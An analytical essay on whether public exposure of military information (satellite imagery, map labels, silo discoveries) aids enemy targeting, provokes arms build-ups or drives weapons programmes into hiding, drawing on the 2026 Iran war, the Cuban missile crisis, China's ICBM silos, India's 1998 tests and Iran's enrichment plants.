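On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, and Iran replied with missiles and drones against American bases around the Gulf. An Associated Press investigation of satellite images, recounted in Ynetnews' *First the radars, then the rest* (2026), found that by the end of August more than 115 strikes by Iran and its allies had damaged or destroyed structures at 26 military bases and other sites housing American equipment. In the first two days Iran targeted the radars that detect incoming missiles and drones. Later strikes hit aircraft, hangars, warehouses and troop facilities.

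Analysts found few signs of random impacts, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). William Goodhind, an investigator with an open-access research project, thought Iran had deliberately hit accommodation buildings to cause mass casualties. He was commenting on a *Washington Post* review of the damage, also carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). If he is right, Iran knew what many buildings were for as well as where they stood.

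Some of that information was free online. In *How Online Maps Lay Bare the US Military Bases Targeted by Iran*, Vandermeersch (2026) examined four large American bases for the investigative group Bellingcat and found public map labels that identified facilities at each. At one camp in Kuwait, Iranian strikes had destroyed a headquarters, a gym and a self-help facility, all of which Google Maps had labelled. User reviews indicated when the gym was busiest. Vandermeersch confirmed the headquarters label by matching the building to a photograph the US military had published.

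The matches show only that a planner could have used the map. Iran would have wanted to hit a headquarters regardless of how it learned the building's location. A stronger test would compare how often strikes hit labelled and unlabelled buildings of the same kind. The experts Vandermeersch consulted thought such information could have helped Iran choose targets, but cautioned that Iran had other sources of intelligence.

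Russia may have been one of them. In April Reuters reported a Ukrainian intelligence assessment that Russian satellites had made at least 24 surveys across 11 countries and that Russia had shared the images with Iran, according to Ynetnews' *Russian satellites helped Iran target US and regional sites* (2026). Ukraine had an obvious interest in publicising the accusation. In September CNN reported, citing two US officials and satellite tracking data, that Russian satellites had passed over a Saudi air base before an Iranian attack in March that injured 12 American soldiers and destroyed a radar aircraft, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran reportedly used Russian satellites to target US bases in Middle East*. But CNN found no proof that data from the satellites had reached Iran, according to the Ukrainian news agency УНН's *Спутники РФ могли помочь Ирану уничтожить американский самолёт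 E-3 Sentry* (2026).

A third report, *Russian satellites help Iran's allies strike Saudi, say data and officials* (El Deeb and Magdy, 2026), drew on work by a Geneva firm, AURORAH. The firm examined 40 attacks on Saudi Arabia by Yemen's Houthis and by Iraqi militias, and found that Russian satellites had passed overhead in the days before and after every one. Its founder, Nawaf Obaid, called this a "100 per cent match". This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because satellites circle the earth constantly and any window of several days is likely to include a pass. The 40 attacks would need to be compared with quiet weeks and with sites that nobody attacked. The firm also said that it had not intercepted any transfer of intelligence, according to EconoTimes' *Russian Satellite Activity Near Saudi Attacks Does Not Prove Data Sharing* (2026). The report is also not fully independent of CNN's,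 which had quoted Obaid as an expert.

The better evidence is testimony from people in a position to know. Three officials, one of them a senior Houthi, told El Deeb and Magdy that Iran's allies had benefited from Russian intelligence, and a private analyst agreed. Iranian advisers in the field analysed the material and passed it on. The overflights are consistent with this testimony but add little to it.

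### What the enemy already knew

People who publish images usually reply that any enemy able to attack a site already knows where it is. That fits the American bases well, since they had operated openly for years, but it is less convincing for other attackers and other kinds of information. Publishing a fact helps an enemy only if the enemy would not otherwise have learned it in time to use it.

Strong states would usually have found the target without the publication. The United States, Russia and China have their own reconnaissance satellites and analysts, and can look at a site again whenever they want. An outside analyst may occasionally notice something they missed, such as an empty-looking building, but they would normally check it themselves before planning an attack around it, so for them publication mostly changes the politics.

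Iran is a harder case because it could get satellite images from others. In May 2026 the United States sanctioned several companies over satellite images of American forces. The U.S. Department of State's *Fact Sheet* (2026) accused firms of enabling Iranian strikes. According to an editorial from VOA, the US government's broadcaster, one Chinese company, Earth Eye, was accused of supplying images to Iran, while another, MizarVision, was accused of publishing images of American military activity for anyone to see. If Iran already had Earth Eye's images, and perhaps Russia's, then MizarVision's partly duplicated them.

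Images that duplicate what an enemy already has can still be useful to it. A commander with few accurate missiles may fire one only after a second source confirms the target, and free images can save time or replace a supplier that drops out. Zwartz and Calderwood (2026), in *Chinese satellite imagery of Middle East bases is helping Iran*, reported for Australia's ABC that US intelligence believed MizarVision's pictures were helping Iran identify targets. China in Space's *U.S. Sanctions Three Chinese Space Firms Over Alleged Iran Ties* called the American accusations against MizarVision vague, and suggested that the company's real offence was continuing to share images of the region after American firms had stopped. The public evidence does not establish how much the pictures added to what Iran already had.

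Armed groups have the most to gain from publication in principle, since they have no satellites and little money to buy images. But a group also needs a weapon that can reach the target. Iran, the Houthis' patron, reportedly supplied them with intelligence through its advisers, so they had less need of published images. Publication would make the biggest difference to a group that had long-range drones but no state to provide intelligence. Cheap drones make such a group more plausible, although Ukraine's state security service took a year and a half to prepare its 2025 attack.

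### Old locations and fresh details

The claim that the enemy already knows is most often true of lasting facts, such as the location of a runway, a headquarters or a silo. These sites stay in place for decades, so anyone who wants to find them has plenty of time, and publishing their locations again seldom changes much.

It is much less often true of facts that change. Iran knew where the Saudi air base was, but to destroy a particular radar aircraft there it needed to know that the aircraft had arrived and where it was parked. MizarVision published its first large set of images on 20 February, eight days before the war, and they showed American aircraft moving to an air base in Israel, according to NDTV's *China's Eyes In Space Exposed US War Machine Before 1st Bomb Fell*. Troops also reveal such details. Task & Purpose (2026) reported in August that hundreds of service members in the Middle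 East were still sharing their locations through fitness apps, eight years after the military first learned of the problem.

Those eight days also provide some evidence about crisis stability. Iran could see American forces gathering within range and had a reason to hit them before they attacked, but it waited until the bombing began. Fresh images did not compel Iran to strike first. It may have held back because it hoped for a settlement or feared a heavier attack, so this one case can't show that such images are harmless in a crisis.

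Recent details about a target lose their value when it moves, and lasting details, such as the location of a barracks, sometimes do too. American commanders reportedly dispersed their personnel early in the war because several bases had become too dangerous to run normally. A map that correctly labels a barracks is less useful to an attacker once the soldiers have left. Missile silos and half-built reactors are harder to empty, so their locations tend to stay useful for longer.

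## The case that exposure provokes arms build-ups

Exposure can lead states to build more weapons in two ways. If it shows that a state is stronger than its rivals thought, the rivals may arm in response. If it shows that a state is weaker than it claimed, that state may hurry to catch up. The exposed state already knew it was weak, but its rivals' uncertainty had been protecting it, and once that is gone it may need real weapons instead.

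### Gilpatric's speech

On 21 October 1961, a month after US intelligence agencies had cut their estimate of Soviet missiles, Gilpatric spoke to the Business Council, a group of corporate leaders, in Hot Springs, Virginia. He said the Iron Curtain was "not so impenetrable" that Americans had to take the Kremlin's boasts at face value. According to Real Time 1960s' *Kennedy spokesman*, he also said a nuclear attack on the United States would be "an act of self-destruction". President Kennedy and the State Department had approved the speech, according to Time's *Our Real Strength*, which printed extracts.

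In *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Roswell Gilpatric, 1986* (American Archive of Public Broadcasting, 1986), Gilpatric said the speech was meant to convince the Soviet Union that the administration was ready to meet any threat to Berlin. It was also meant to persuade NATO allies to accept a strategy that relied more on conventional forces. He said the speech had made his talks with the British, Italian and West German defence ministers easier, but he offered no evidence of its effect in Moscow.

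McNamara had already told reporters informally that the feared Soviet lead did not exist. Gilpatric told WGBH, a Boston public broadcaster, that he, McNamara and another Pentagon official, Paul Nitze, had made further statements before Hot Springs. Those earlier remarks had embarrassed the White House, but the president had read the Hot Springs speech in advance. It showed Khrushchev, his allies and his critics at home that the American government no longer believed his claims about Soviet missiles.

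### Khrushchev's decision to send missiles to Cuba

Seven months later, on 21 May 1962, Khrushchev formally proposed putting ballistic missiles in Cuba to the Presidium, the top Soviet leadership body. Some historians think he was trying to correct the weakness that Gilpatric had made public.

The choice of weapon supports this argument. The Soviets had few ICBMs but hundreds of launchers for shorter-range missiles, which could reach the United States only from much closer. Shipping some of those to Cuba was far quicker than building more ICBMs. Khrushchev also wrote in his memoirs that the missiles would have evened the balance of power as well as protecting Cuba.

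Other evidence suggests that Khrushchev was mainly thinking of Cuba. The notes of the May meeting list his proposal under "Regarding assistance to Cuba", according to an essay from ISSF, a forum for scholars of international security. In a speech in December 1962, he said he had sent arms to help the island restrain aggression, and mentioned raids, bombardments and infiltration by parachutists, according to a newspaper report in Papers Past, a New Zealand archive. This explanation suited him, since he had just withdrawn the missiles and could point to an American promise not to invade. But Cuba was in real danger, as the United States had backed an invasion by Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs in April 1961.

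Gilpatric did not consider the missiles a major strategic move. In WGBH's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age*, he called them an important tactical step that would have complicated American policy on NATO and Berlin. This was an American judgement, and Khrushchev may have valued the missiles more highly. According to the ISSF essay, historians mostly agree on the documents' contents but disagree about what to infer from them.

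Khrushchev could easily have wanted both to protect Cuba and to narrow the American lead, but it is harder to show that the speech influenced him separately from the lead itself. He knew how few ICBMs he had, and the United States was building quickly. The Air Force had asked for 2,000 Minuteman ICBMs, and McNamara and Gilpatric reduced that but still recommended 1,000. Khrushchev had also learned about the American study of a first strike. Any of this could have made him want missiles near the United States, even without the speech. The speech probably made his bluff less useful, which is a plausible reason to replace it with real capability, but this evidence doesn't show that the speech led to his decision.

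### How doubt can take the place of weapons

Baliga and Sjöström (2008), in *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation*, worked out mathematically when doubt about whether a country is armed can substitute for weapons. They were thinking of small powers facing a large one. Saddam Hussein, for example, told his inner circle that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction, but rejected a suggestion to remove all doubt because he thought doing so would encourage his enemies to attack.

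In the model, A is a big power with advanced weapons and B is a small power that starts without any. B decides whether to pay for a weapons programme, which may fail, and only B learns the result. B can then admit inspectors, who never make mistakes, or refuse them. Finally, A decides whether to attack.

B doesn't know what kind of leader A has. A dove gains nothing from attacking. A hawk will attack whether or not B is armed. An opportunist will attack an unarmed B but prefers to leave an armed one alone. A is also unsure about B. There is a small chance that B is "crazy" and might, for example, share its weapons with terrorists. Inspectors can find weapons but can't tell whether B is crazy.

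Baliga and Sjöström make three main assumptions:

- Opportunists prefer not to fight an armed B, but would change their minds if they became certain that B was crazy.
- Inspections cost B very little, so it refuses them only for strategic reasons.
- Weapons are cheap enough that even a normal B would try to get them if it could not hide whether it had succeeded.

An example with invented numbers shows why disclosure matters. Suppose A has a 40 per cent chance of being a dove, 50 per cent of being an opportunist and 10 per cent of being a hawk. B loses 100 if attacked while unarmed and 10 if attacked while armed. The programme costs 20 and works half the time.

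If A will learn whether B is armed, an unarmed B faces a 60 per cent chance of attack and an expected loss of 60. Only hawks would attack an armed B, so its expected loss is 1. Getting weapons is therefore worth 59 to B, and a programme with an even chance of success is worth 29.5. That is more than the programme costs, so B always tries to arm.

If A can't learn whether B has weapons, its chance of attacking, *q*, is the same either way. Weapons then help B only by reducing the damage from an attack by 90, so an even chance of having them is worth 45*q*. B gains by arming only if *q* is above about 44 per cent. But if B never armed, opportunists would work that out and attack. For suitable values of the other payoffs, B arms just often enough to deter some opportunists and keep *q* at about 44 per cent.

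Baliga and Sjöström point out that if only B knows how much its programme would cost, it can arm when the cost is low and refrain when it is high, and A will be just as uncertain as if B had chosen at random. If B succeeds in arming, it also has a reason to stay quiet, because A might take an unexpected disclosure as a sign that B was crazy.

Forced disclosure therefore makes B more likely to arm, but in this example it also makes war less likely. With disclosure, B is armed half the time and A's overall chance of attacking is 35 per cent, compared with 44 per cent under ambiguity. The difference comes from opportunists who, under ambiguity, attack an armed B by mistake. Baliga and Sjöström find that B can be better or worse off under ambiguity, depending on how many of A's possible leaders would make such mistakes and how many would be deterred by doubt. Critics of exposure can therefore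 use the model to argue that exposure encourages arming, but not necessarily that it makes attacks more likely.

The argument about arming holds only when weapons are neither too expensive nor too cheap. If they cost so much that B would stay unarmed even when A is watching, A loses nothing by looking. If they are so cheap that B will probably arm anyway, at least the opportunistic leaders A might have would rather know whether B has succeeded. At costs in between, every kind of leader A might have can be better off not knowing.

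The model also concerns disclosure that B expects when it decides whether to arm. A single leak may come years after that decision. It can still affect later decisions by convincing B or other states that they won't be able to keep such secrets, but this effect is weaker than that of guaranteed inspection. Baliga and Sjöström also show that A can sometimes do better by choosing when to demand inspections. If A is an opportunist, it demands them, while a hawkish or dovish A sends a conciliatory message and leaves B's status unclear. An analyst who publishes without asking takes that choice away from both governments.

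The main version of the model leaves out leaders who would attack only because they suspected B of having weapons. This omission matters for Iraq, because the United States invaded in 2003 after accusing Saddam of hiding weapons he no longer had. Convincing proof that they were gone would have undercut the main public argument for war. In a later model, *Strategic ambiguity about military capacity with multiple adversaries*, a state faces two enemies, one tempted to attack if it is weak and the other if it is becoming strong. Whether ambiguity benefits the state then depends on how hawkish each enemy is and how good its intelligence is.

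### China's new missile silos

The 2021 discoveries in China revealed a rival's strength. China had about 20 operational ICBM silos at the time, and in just over six weeks researchers announced three fields that now contain another 320 silos.

| Field | Who found it | Made public in 2021 | Silos reported then | Silos by 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yumen, Gansu | Decker Eveleth, working with Jeffrey Lewis at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies | 30 June | About 120 | 120 |
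| Hami, Xinjiang | Matt Korda and Hans Kristensen, Federation of American Scientists | 26 July | 110 | 110 |
| Yulin, Inner Mongolia | Roderick Lee, China Aerospace Studies Institute, a US Air Force research body | 12 August | At least 29 | 90 |

Lewis and Eveleth (2021), in *Chinese ICBM Silos*, said they recognised the shelters over each site because researchers had seen similar ones at a Chinese missile training area. Lewis strongly suspected that China would build more silos than missiles and move the missiles between them, much as the United States had once planned to do with the MX. Eveleth was neutral on this. The pictures showed room for more missiles, but not how many China would install.

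US Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces, welcomed the discoveries. After the second one, it tweeted that the public "has discovered what we have been saying all along", according to BusinessWorld. In August its commander, Admiral Charles Richard, called China's expansion a "strategic breakout" and encouraged people who enjoyed looking at satellite images to keep looking. "I usually have to pay someone to do that," he said, according to The War Zone's *Strategic Command Boss Encourages People To Keep Looking*. Later that month, in a public discussion transcribed in Heinrichs's *A Conversation with Admiral Richard*, he declined to confirm individual fields but said it would be unwise to assume that China had finished. He also rejected the idea that China was responding to the United States, saying that US nuclear forces had only become older and smaller for 30 years.

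*New Chinese Missile Silo Fields Discovered* (Bugos and Masterson, 2021) reports that Republicans in Congress called for faster modernisation of American nuclear weapons. The defence authorisation law for fiscal 2022 then required Strategic Command to notify Congress if China overtook the United States on certain measures of nuclear strength. In January 2023 the command reported that China had more ICBM launchers than the United States. Four lawmakers responded that the United States would need "higher numbers and new capabilities" (The Washington Times, 2023). Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, cautioned that launchers were only one part of a nuclear force (Federal Times, *China surpasses US in number of ICBM launchers*, 2023).

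Beijing has never clearly acknowledged the silos. In July 2021 the Foreign Ministry said it was not aware of the reports about Hami. Chinese military commentators told the *South China Morning Post* that such silos would be obsolete and too easy to attack (Liu and Huang, 2021, *Is China building a vast network of nuclear missile silos?*). In January 2022 Fu Cong, a senior arms-control official, denied that China was expanding its arsenal and said it was only modernising it (DW, 2022, *China*). A Chinese government paper of November 2025 promised to keep nuclear forces "at the minimum level required for national security" but did not acknowledge the build-up (Liang, 2026, *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity*).

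Kristensen, Korda and colleagues estimate in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (2026) that China has about 620 warheads. In its December 2025 report, the Pentagon put the number in the low 600s through 2024 and noted that production had slowed, but still expected China to have more than 1,000 by 2030. The United States has about 3,700 and Russia about 4,300, according to Breaking Defense's *China military buildup leaves US increasingly vulnerable* (2025).

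The Pentagon also thinks China has put missiles in more than 100 of the new silos. Kristensen and colleagues searched commercial images and found no sign of widespread loading, though they don't rule it out. They can match the Pentagon's warhead total only by assigning as many as 160 warheads to the new silos. Five years after the discoveries, outsiders can count the silos but still have to rely on the US government for how many are in use.

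### Whether publication changed policy

The US government probably knew about the silos before the public did. The political scientists Theo Milonopoulos and Erik Lin-Greenberg argued in Good Authority that US intelligence was much better than anything a think tank could buy. They suggested the government might have stayed silent to protect its sources, or to avoid domestic pressure for a more confrontational policy towards Beijing.

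Official statements suggest that military planners already expected a Chinese build-up. In 2018 the Pentagon said China appeared to be considering silos for its newest ICBM. In 2019 the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency predicted that China would at least double its nuclear stockpile within a decade, and in April 2021 his successor told the Senate that China was on course to exceed that forecast. If these officials were drawing on secret pictures of the same construction, the published pictures gave planners little new information.

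The exposure did change the public argument. Kristensen and Korda (2021) noted that officials had warned of a Chinese build-up for years without giving the public supporting details. The new images appear to have convinced some people who had doubted the Pentagon's forecasts, according to The War Zone. They also gave officials evidence to discuss without declassifying anything. In 2022 the head of U.S. Strategic Command was still citing commercial images when he described the threat. The Pentagon did not include the location and layout of the three fields in its annual report until December 2025, according to The Washington Times (2025).

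Public arguments can affect budgets, and the notification law suggests that members of Congress wanted regular evidence to use in this one. But Congress also had access to classified briefings, and many of the lawmakers who demanded more weapons had already wanted them. Kristensen and Korda predicted that most people would use the discoveries to confirm what they already believed. They also doubted that the Biden administration's nuclear policy review would recommend a larger arsenal.

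The American stockpile had not grown by late 2025, but this is only weak evidence that publishing the silo images had no effect. New warheads take years to make, so a programme that Congress approved because of the images might not yet have produced any weapons. Until February 2026, a treaty with Russia also limited how many warheads the United States could deploy.

### Build-ups that began before the exposure

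Exposure is to blame for a build-up only if the state would have built less without it. This is difficult to show because weapons programmes usually begin years before anyone exposes them. China started work at Yumen in March 2020, 15 months before the first pictures of the site were published. It had been building silos at a missile training area since at least 2018, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *China's Expanding Missile Training Area*. So publication couldn't have caused the expansion it revealed. Kristensen and colleagues think China had several motives, including protecting its missiles from a first strike, getting past missile defences and gaining prestige. The United States was also already committed to modernising its nuclear forces when the discoveries gave supporters of that programme a new argument.

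Large build-ups are also easier to find than small ones. An analyst is far more likely to notice three fields covering thousands of square kilometres of desert than a few extra missiles in existing garages. Exposures would therefore tend to coincide with build-ups even if they never caused any.

The US estimate of September 1961, made a month before Gilpatric's speech, correctly forecast the number of Soviet ICBM launchers in mid-1963. The speech therefore doesn't seem to have sped up deployment in the 20 months after it, although launchers that the Soviets ordered in response might have appeared later.

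China's nuclear stockpile grew much faster than forecast in 2019. The Pentagon estimated it in the low 200s of warheads in 2020 and above 600 in 2024. But American intelligence already expected faster growth two months before the first silo field became public, so at least some of the acceleration came before the exposure.

Cuba is a better test of timing because the missiles already existed and Khrushchev could send them within months. His proposal clearly came after the speech, but we lack a record of Soviet leaders discussing the failure of their bluff when they decided to send the missiles. The equivalent evidence in the Chinese case would be that American officials decided to build or deploy more weapons because of the published images, and would not have done so based on the secret ones alone.

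## The case that exposure drives programmes further into hiding

Exposure can also help a state hide its programme better. The state learns from the publication which signs gave the programme away and removes them, so outsiders know less than before.

Suppose a programme produces four signs, such as new fencing, a heap of excavated earth, a power line and unusual purchases. If outsiders have an independent 40 per cent chance of noticing each sign, they have an 87 per cent chance of noticing at least one. If the state responds to exposure by removing two of these signs from its next programme, that chance falls to 64 per cent.

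States have several ways to remove or disguise such signs, and most of them leave something behind.

| Means of hiding | What outsiders lose | What may still show |
|---|---|---|
| Burying a site | The layout and contents of the buildings | Excavated earth, new roads, tunnel entrances |
| Dispersing work among small sites | One large place to watch | Traffic between the sites; more people who could talk |
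| Building decoys | Confidence in their counts | Too little everyday activity around the fakes |
| Working between satellite passes | Pictures of work in progress | Changes from one picture to the next |
| Limiting publication | Images, records or scientific papers | The gap in what is normally available |

Better hiding doesn't always make a rivalry worse. In the earlier missile example, each state needed 140 missiles because the other might be hiding 40. If new tunnels mean the other might be hiding 60, each state needs 160. But tunnels also protect missiles from attack. If they cut *k*, the average number of missiles that one attacking missile destroys, from 0.5 to 0.3, each state needs only about 97. The danger is greater when a state hides an unfinished programme, because its enemies may fear the programme without being deterred by it.

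### India's surprise tests

India's nuclear tests of 1998 are the usual example of a state learning from exposure. In December 1995 American satellites photographed preparations at the Pokhran test range in Rajasthan. The US ambassador, Frank Wisner, showed satellite evidence to a senior Indian official, *The New York Times* reported the preparations, and President Clinton telephoned the Indian prime minister. India did not test at that time. But US intelligence gave no warning before India exploded three nuclear devices at the same range on 11 May 1998 and two more on 13 May.

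By then the Indian engineers had a good idea of what American analysts looked for. The Indian journalist Raj Chengappa describes their precautions in *Weapons of Peace* (2000). They worked mostly at night and returned heavy equipment to its usual place before morning, so that successive pictures would look the same. They shaped excavated sand to resemble dunes and hid cables under sand and plants. Scientists travelled under false names and wore army uniforms at the range.

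Other things helped India too. It had dug its main shafts years earlier, so it had little construction left to hide. The party that took power in March 1998 had openly campaigned for nuclear weapons, but a review led by a retired American admiral, David Jeremiah, found that US officials had assumed it would act as they would in its place. Press reports at the time said a satellite photographed clear signs of a test about six hours before the first explosions. The analysts were not on alert and saw the pictures too late.

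The 1995 confrontation may still have been worthwhile. If it stopped a test, the United States gained almost two and a half years in return for being surprised later. Accounts differ, however, on whether the prime minister had decided to test at all. The case is also weak evidence against publication in particular, because Wisner had presented the evidence in private and India could have learned much the same lesson without any press coverage.

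### Iran's buried enrichment plants

Iran's case is harder to interpret because exposure, sabotage, sanctions and bombing came one after another. The dispute is over enrichment, which makes uranium usable in power stations or, if taken further, in bombs.

In August 2002 the National Council of Resistance of Iran, the group that later made the false claim about a Tehran basement, announced that Iran was building secret nuclear sites at Natanz and Arak, and described Natanz as a fuel plant. That December the Institute for Science and International Security published satellite images and identified Natanz as a probable enrichment plant. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, visited in February 2003 and found underground halls meant for about 50,000 centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium.

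Iran had started digging at Natanz before the announcement, and Israel's bombing of Osirak had already given governments in the region a reason to build underground, so Iran did not get the idea from being exposed.

At first, the exposure made Iran's programme more open. In October 2003 Iran agreed with Britain, France and Germany to suspend enrichment and accept stricter inspections. In a November 2007 National Intelligence Estimate, US agencies judged with high confidence that Iran had also halted its secret weapons work in autumn 2003, mainly because of the pressure that followed the exposure of its undeclared activities. The American invasion of Iraq in March 2003 may also have frightened Iranian leaders.

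Iran also destroyed evidence. In 2004 satellite images showed that it had demolished Lavizan-Shian, a military research site in Tehran that the opposition group had named the year before, and scraped away soil. Iran said it had returned the land to the city after a dispute. The clearance probably made it harder to find out what had happened there, but it also drew attention to the site, and inspectors went to take samples.

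Fordow, an enrichment plant inside a mountain near the city of Qom, is the best evidence that exposure drove Iran's nuclear programme further into hiding. Iran told the IAEA that it chose the site in the second half of 2007 as a back-up, because its enemies were threatening to bomb Natanz. They could hardly have threatened Natanz openly if it had stayed secret. But the IAEA had satellite images showing construction at Fordow between 2002 and 2004 and again from 2006. Iran's account could still be roughly true if the early work was for something other than enrichment, but if it was for enrichment, Iran may have planned a second hidden plant before the first had caused it much trouble.

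In any case, Iran failed to keep its Fordow enrichment plant secret. Western intelligence agencies had been watching the site, and Iran declared it to the IAEA in September 2009, apparently after learning that they knew about it. American, British and French leaders revealed the plant publicly four days later. Inspectors were visiting by October, about two years before it began enriching uranium.

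Burying the plant also created a risk of early attack. By early 2012 Israel's defence minister, Ehud Barak, was warning that Iran would soon enter a "zone of immunity" in which an Israeli attack could no longer stop it. In the earlier example of preventive attack, striking a nearly finished plant brought the attacker an expected gain of 48 and losses of 20. If burial cuts the chance of success from 60 to 20 per cent, the expected gain falls to 16, which is less than the losses, and the attacker should hold back. But an attacker that sees the tunnels being dug has a reason to strike before they are finished. Israel did not attack then, and the 2015 nuclear agreement removed much of the pressure to do so.

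Under that agreement Iran stopped enriching at Fordow, cut the number of centrifuges at Natanz and let inspectors monitor its uranium mills and centrifuge workshops. Exposure helped make the agreement possible, since negotiators could not have limited plants they did not know about, but years of sanctions and bargaining came between the two. Thirteen years after the first announcement, outsiders knew far more about Iran's programme than they had before it.

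Inspectors later lost access in Iran, mostly for reasons other than exposure. The United States left the 2015 nuclear agreement in 2018. In July 2020 a fire damaged the "industrial shed" at Natanz. Iran blamed sabotage and announced that it would build a replacement inside a nearby mountain. It ended the agreement's stricter inspections in February 2021, under a law passed after the assassination of a leading nuclear scientist, and removed IAEA cameras in 2022. After Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran suspended cooperation with the agency. Inspectors could no longer confirm the location of about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched close to weapons grade.

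The Natanz announcement began the public dispute, but the war didn't begin until more than 23 years later, in February 2026. Iran's later enrichment and the collapse of the agreement were much more direct causes of the attacks. An attack also gives a state a stronger reason to hide its programme than exposure does. Exposure may have contributed to Iran's decision to build Fordow, but Iran moved later work into the mountain near Natanz after an explosion at a site that was already publicly known.

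### Limits on satellite images in 2026

During the 2026 war the US government tried to restrict images that it feared Iran would use to target American bases. The images had also embarrassed it. On 2 March CNN published pictures of a smoking operations centre in Kuwait where an Iranian drone had killed six American service members. The Pentagon had not yet released details. *Blind Spots* (2026), an article in the *Columbia Journalism Review*, recounts this and the restrictions that followed.

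Reporters also used satellite images to show that an American missile had probably hit a girls' school in Minab, Iran, killing about 175 people. President Trump denied it, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth replied that "open source is not the place to determine what did or did not happen". News organisations later reported that a US military investigation had found American forces responsible, according to GIJN's *Satellite Companies Restrict Journalists’ Access to Images from the Iran War* (2026).

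Much of this work relied on Planet Labs, an American company whose satellites photograph most of the earth's land once a day. On 6 March it began delaying new images of the Gulf and nearby conflict zones by 96 hours. It lengthened the delay to two weeks on 10 March, according to SpaceWar's *US satellite firm extends Middle East image delay* (2026), and extended it to all of Iran. On 4 April Planet stopped general distribution of images taken since about 9 March, saying that the US government had asked all satellite companies to withhold them voluntarily and indefinitely, though it would still release some case by case. Its competitor Vantor also limited access, but told Reuters that the government had not contacted it, according to Al-Monitor (2026).

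The US government can legally order American satellite companies to withhold images under a power known as shutter control, but according to CJR it has never formally done so. A request may be enough when the government is a company's largest customer. Since 2020, the rules have also limited any formal restriction to the smallest area and shortest time necessary, and an indefinite hold across several countries might not meet that requirement.

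Sam Lair, a researcher at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, supported a short delay but doubted the reason for the longer one. "A two-week delay solves the targeting problem," he told CJR, and he guessed that embarrassment explained the rest. Aircraft and troops will usually have moved within two weeks. But older pictures can still show an enemy whether its last strike worked and whether it needs to fire again. CJR found no evidence that Iran had used images from American companies, although any such evidence might well be secret.

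Iran had its own satellite images and published some of them through state-affiliated media. *The Gulf states did not buy imagery independence* (Kelevitch, 2026) recounts how *The Washington Post* found 128 of these images and checked 109 against those from Copernicus, the European Union's free earth-observation programme. The newspaper counted 217 structures and 11 pieces of equipment damaged or destroyed at 15 American military sites, far more than the United States had acknowledged. Iran had reason to show its successes and leave out its misses, but the images appeared genuine, and the reporters found ten damaged structures that Iran had not shown.

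The American restrictions thus did little to hide the damage from Iran, and the public learned about much of it from Iranian pictures. They also reduced what outsiders could see of Iran. For almost four months, independent analysts lost their most frequent source of sharp pictures while Iran's nuclear and missile sites were under attack. Israel National News' *Satellite photos show scope of damage to Iran* (2026) reports that in early July Planet restored about 250,000 images covering nearly 800 Iranian military sites. InternetUA's *Супутник показав ступінь пошкодження військових і ядерних об’єктів Ірану* (2026) reports that the BBC could then examine damage around Bushehr and Isfahan.

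The United States resumed its attacks on 7 July, and by November American companies were again limiting images of the Middle East at its request. *Washington kérésére műholdképeket tartanak vissza a közel-keleti háborúról* (Euronews, 2026) said that the limits also covered Gaza and southern Lebanon, where researchers use such images to assess harm to civilians. *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (Abdel-Ghani, 2026) summarised a *New York Times* opinion video warning that the limits would make Iran's nuclear programme harder to monitor. If that is right, limits meant to protect American forces from exposure have also made it easier for Iran to hide its programme.

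More control may follow, as the House Intelligence Committee has asked the Pentagon and the director of national intelligence to plan broader regulation of commercial satellite companies. Kevin O'Connell, who has headed the US Office of Space Commerce, objected that China can easily supply pictures of the same places, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Коммерческие спутниковые компании ограничивают съемку Ближнего Востока* (2026).

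### When silence gives a secret away

Withholding information can itself expose a programme. In 1940 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov and a colleague discovered that uranium nuclei sometimes split without any outside trigger. Early in 1942 Flyorov, by then an air force lieutenant, went to a university library in Voronezh to see how foreign scientists had responded. He found no response, and he noticed that the leading American nuclear physicists had stopped publishing on fission, the splitting of atoms that makes a bomb possible. He concluded that they were working on a bomb in secret, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet project.

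Flyorov was right to infer secrecy from the lack of new papers on fission. American physicists had begun withholding them in 1940 to keep them from Germany. Flyorov knew that journals had published many papers on the subject after fission was discovered in 1938. One physicist might have changed subject or fallen ill, but a whole field was unlikely to lose interest at once.

Flyorov could not tell from the silence in American journals where the Americans were working, how far they had got or how a bomb would be built. Soviet spies supplied much more, and from the autumn of 1941 they had been passing on British findings that a bomb was feasible. The Soviet government ordered uranium research to resume in September 1942, but it is unclear whether Stalin ever read Flyorov's letter. American secrecy had not hidden the project's existence from Flyorov, but it still kept useful physics out of print.

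Missing satellite images can be just as noticeable. In April 2025, during an American bombing campaign in Yemen, open-source researchers noticed that recent Copernicus images were missing over large parts of the Red Sea but apparently nowhere else, according to Hunterbrook's *EU Restricts Public Access to Satellite Imagery Over Red Sea*. The gaps stood out because Copernicus normally releases its images within hours.

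The EU announced one such limit in 2026 and then tried to withdraw the announcement. On 26 May the United States asked it to delay Copernicus images of part of the Gulf of Oman by 24 hours. The Council of the EU's *Decisión (PESC) 2026/1716 del Consejo* (2026) granted the request on 13 July, on the grounds that other states or armed groups could use the images to threaten the EU or its allies. Two weeks later the Council's *Corrección de errores de la Decisión (PESC) 2026/1716 del Consejo* (2026) declared the decision's publication null and void, but did not state that the delay had ended. A European Commission spokesperson had already confirmed the measure, according to InternetUA's *ЄС відклав оприлюднення супутникових знімків Близького Сходу через запит США* (2026).

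The delay continued. *EU Satellite Imagery Delayed Over Gaza and Parts of West Bank* (Williams, 2026), a Bellingcat investigation, analysed when Copernicus images became available and found delays in four regions. The EU had never announced one of these delays, which began on 28 March and covered the eastern Mediterranean, Gaza and parts of Israel and the West Bank. For example, images of the western half of Hebron taken on 26 October did not appear until the next day. A week after the investigation, the Commission acknowledged "restrictive measures" but would not confirm where they applied, according to Noovo Info's *L'UE restreint la diffusion de ses images satellitaires au Moyen-Orient* (2026).

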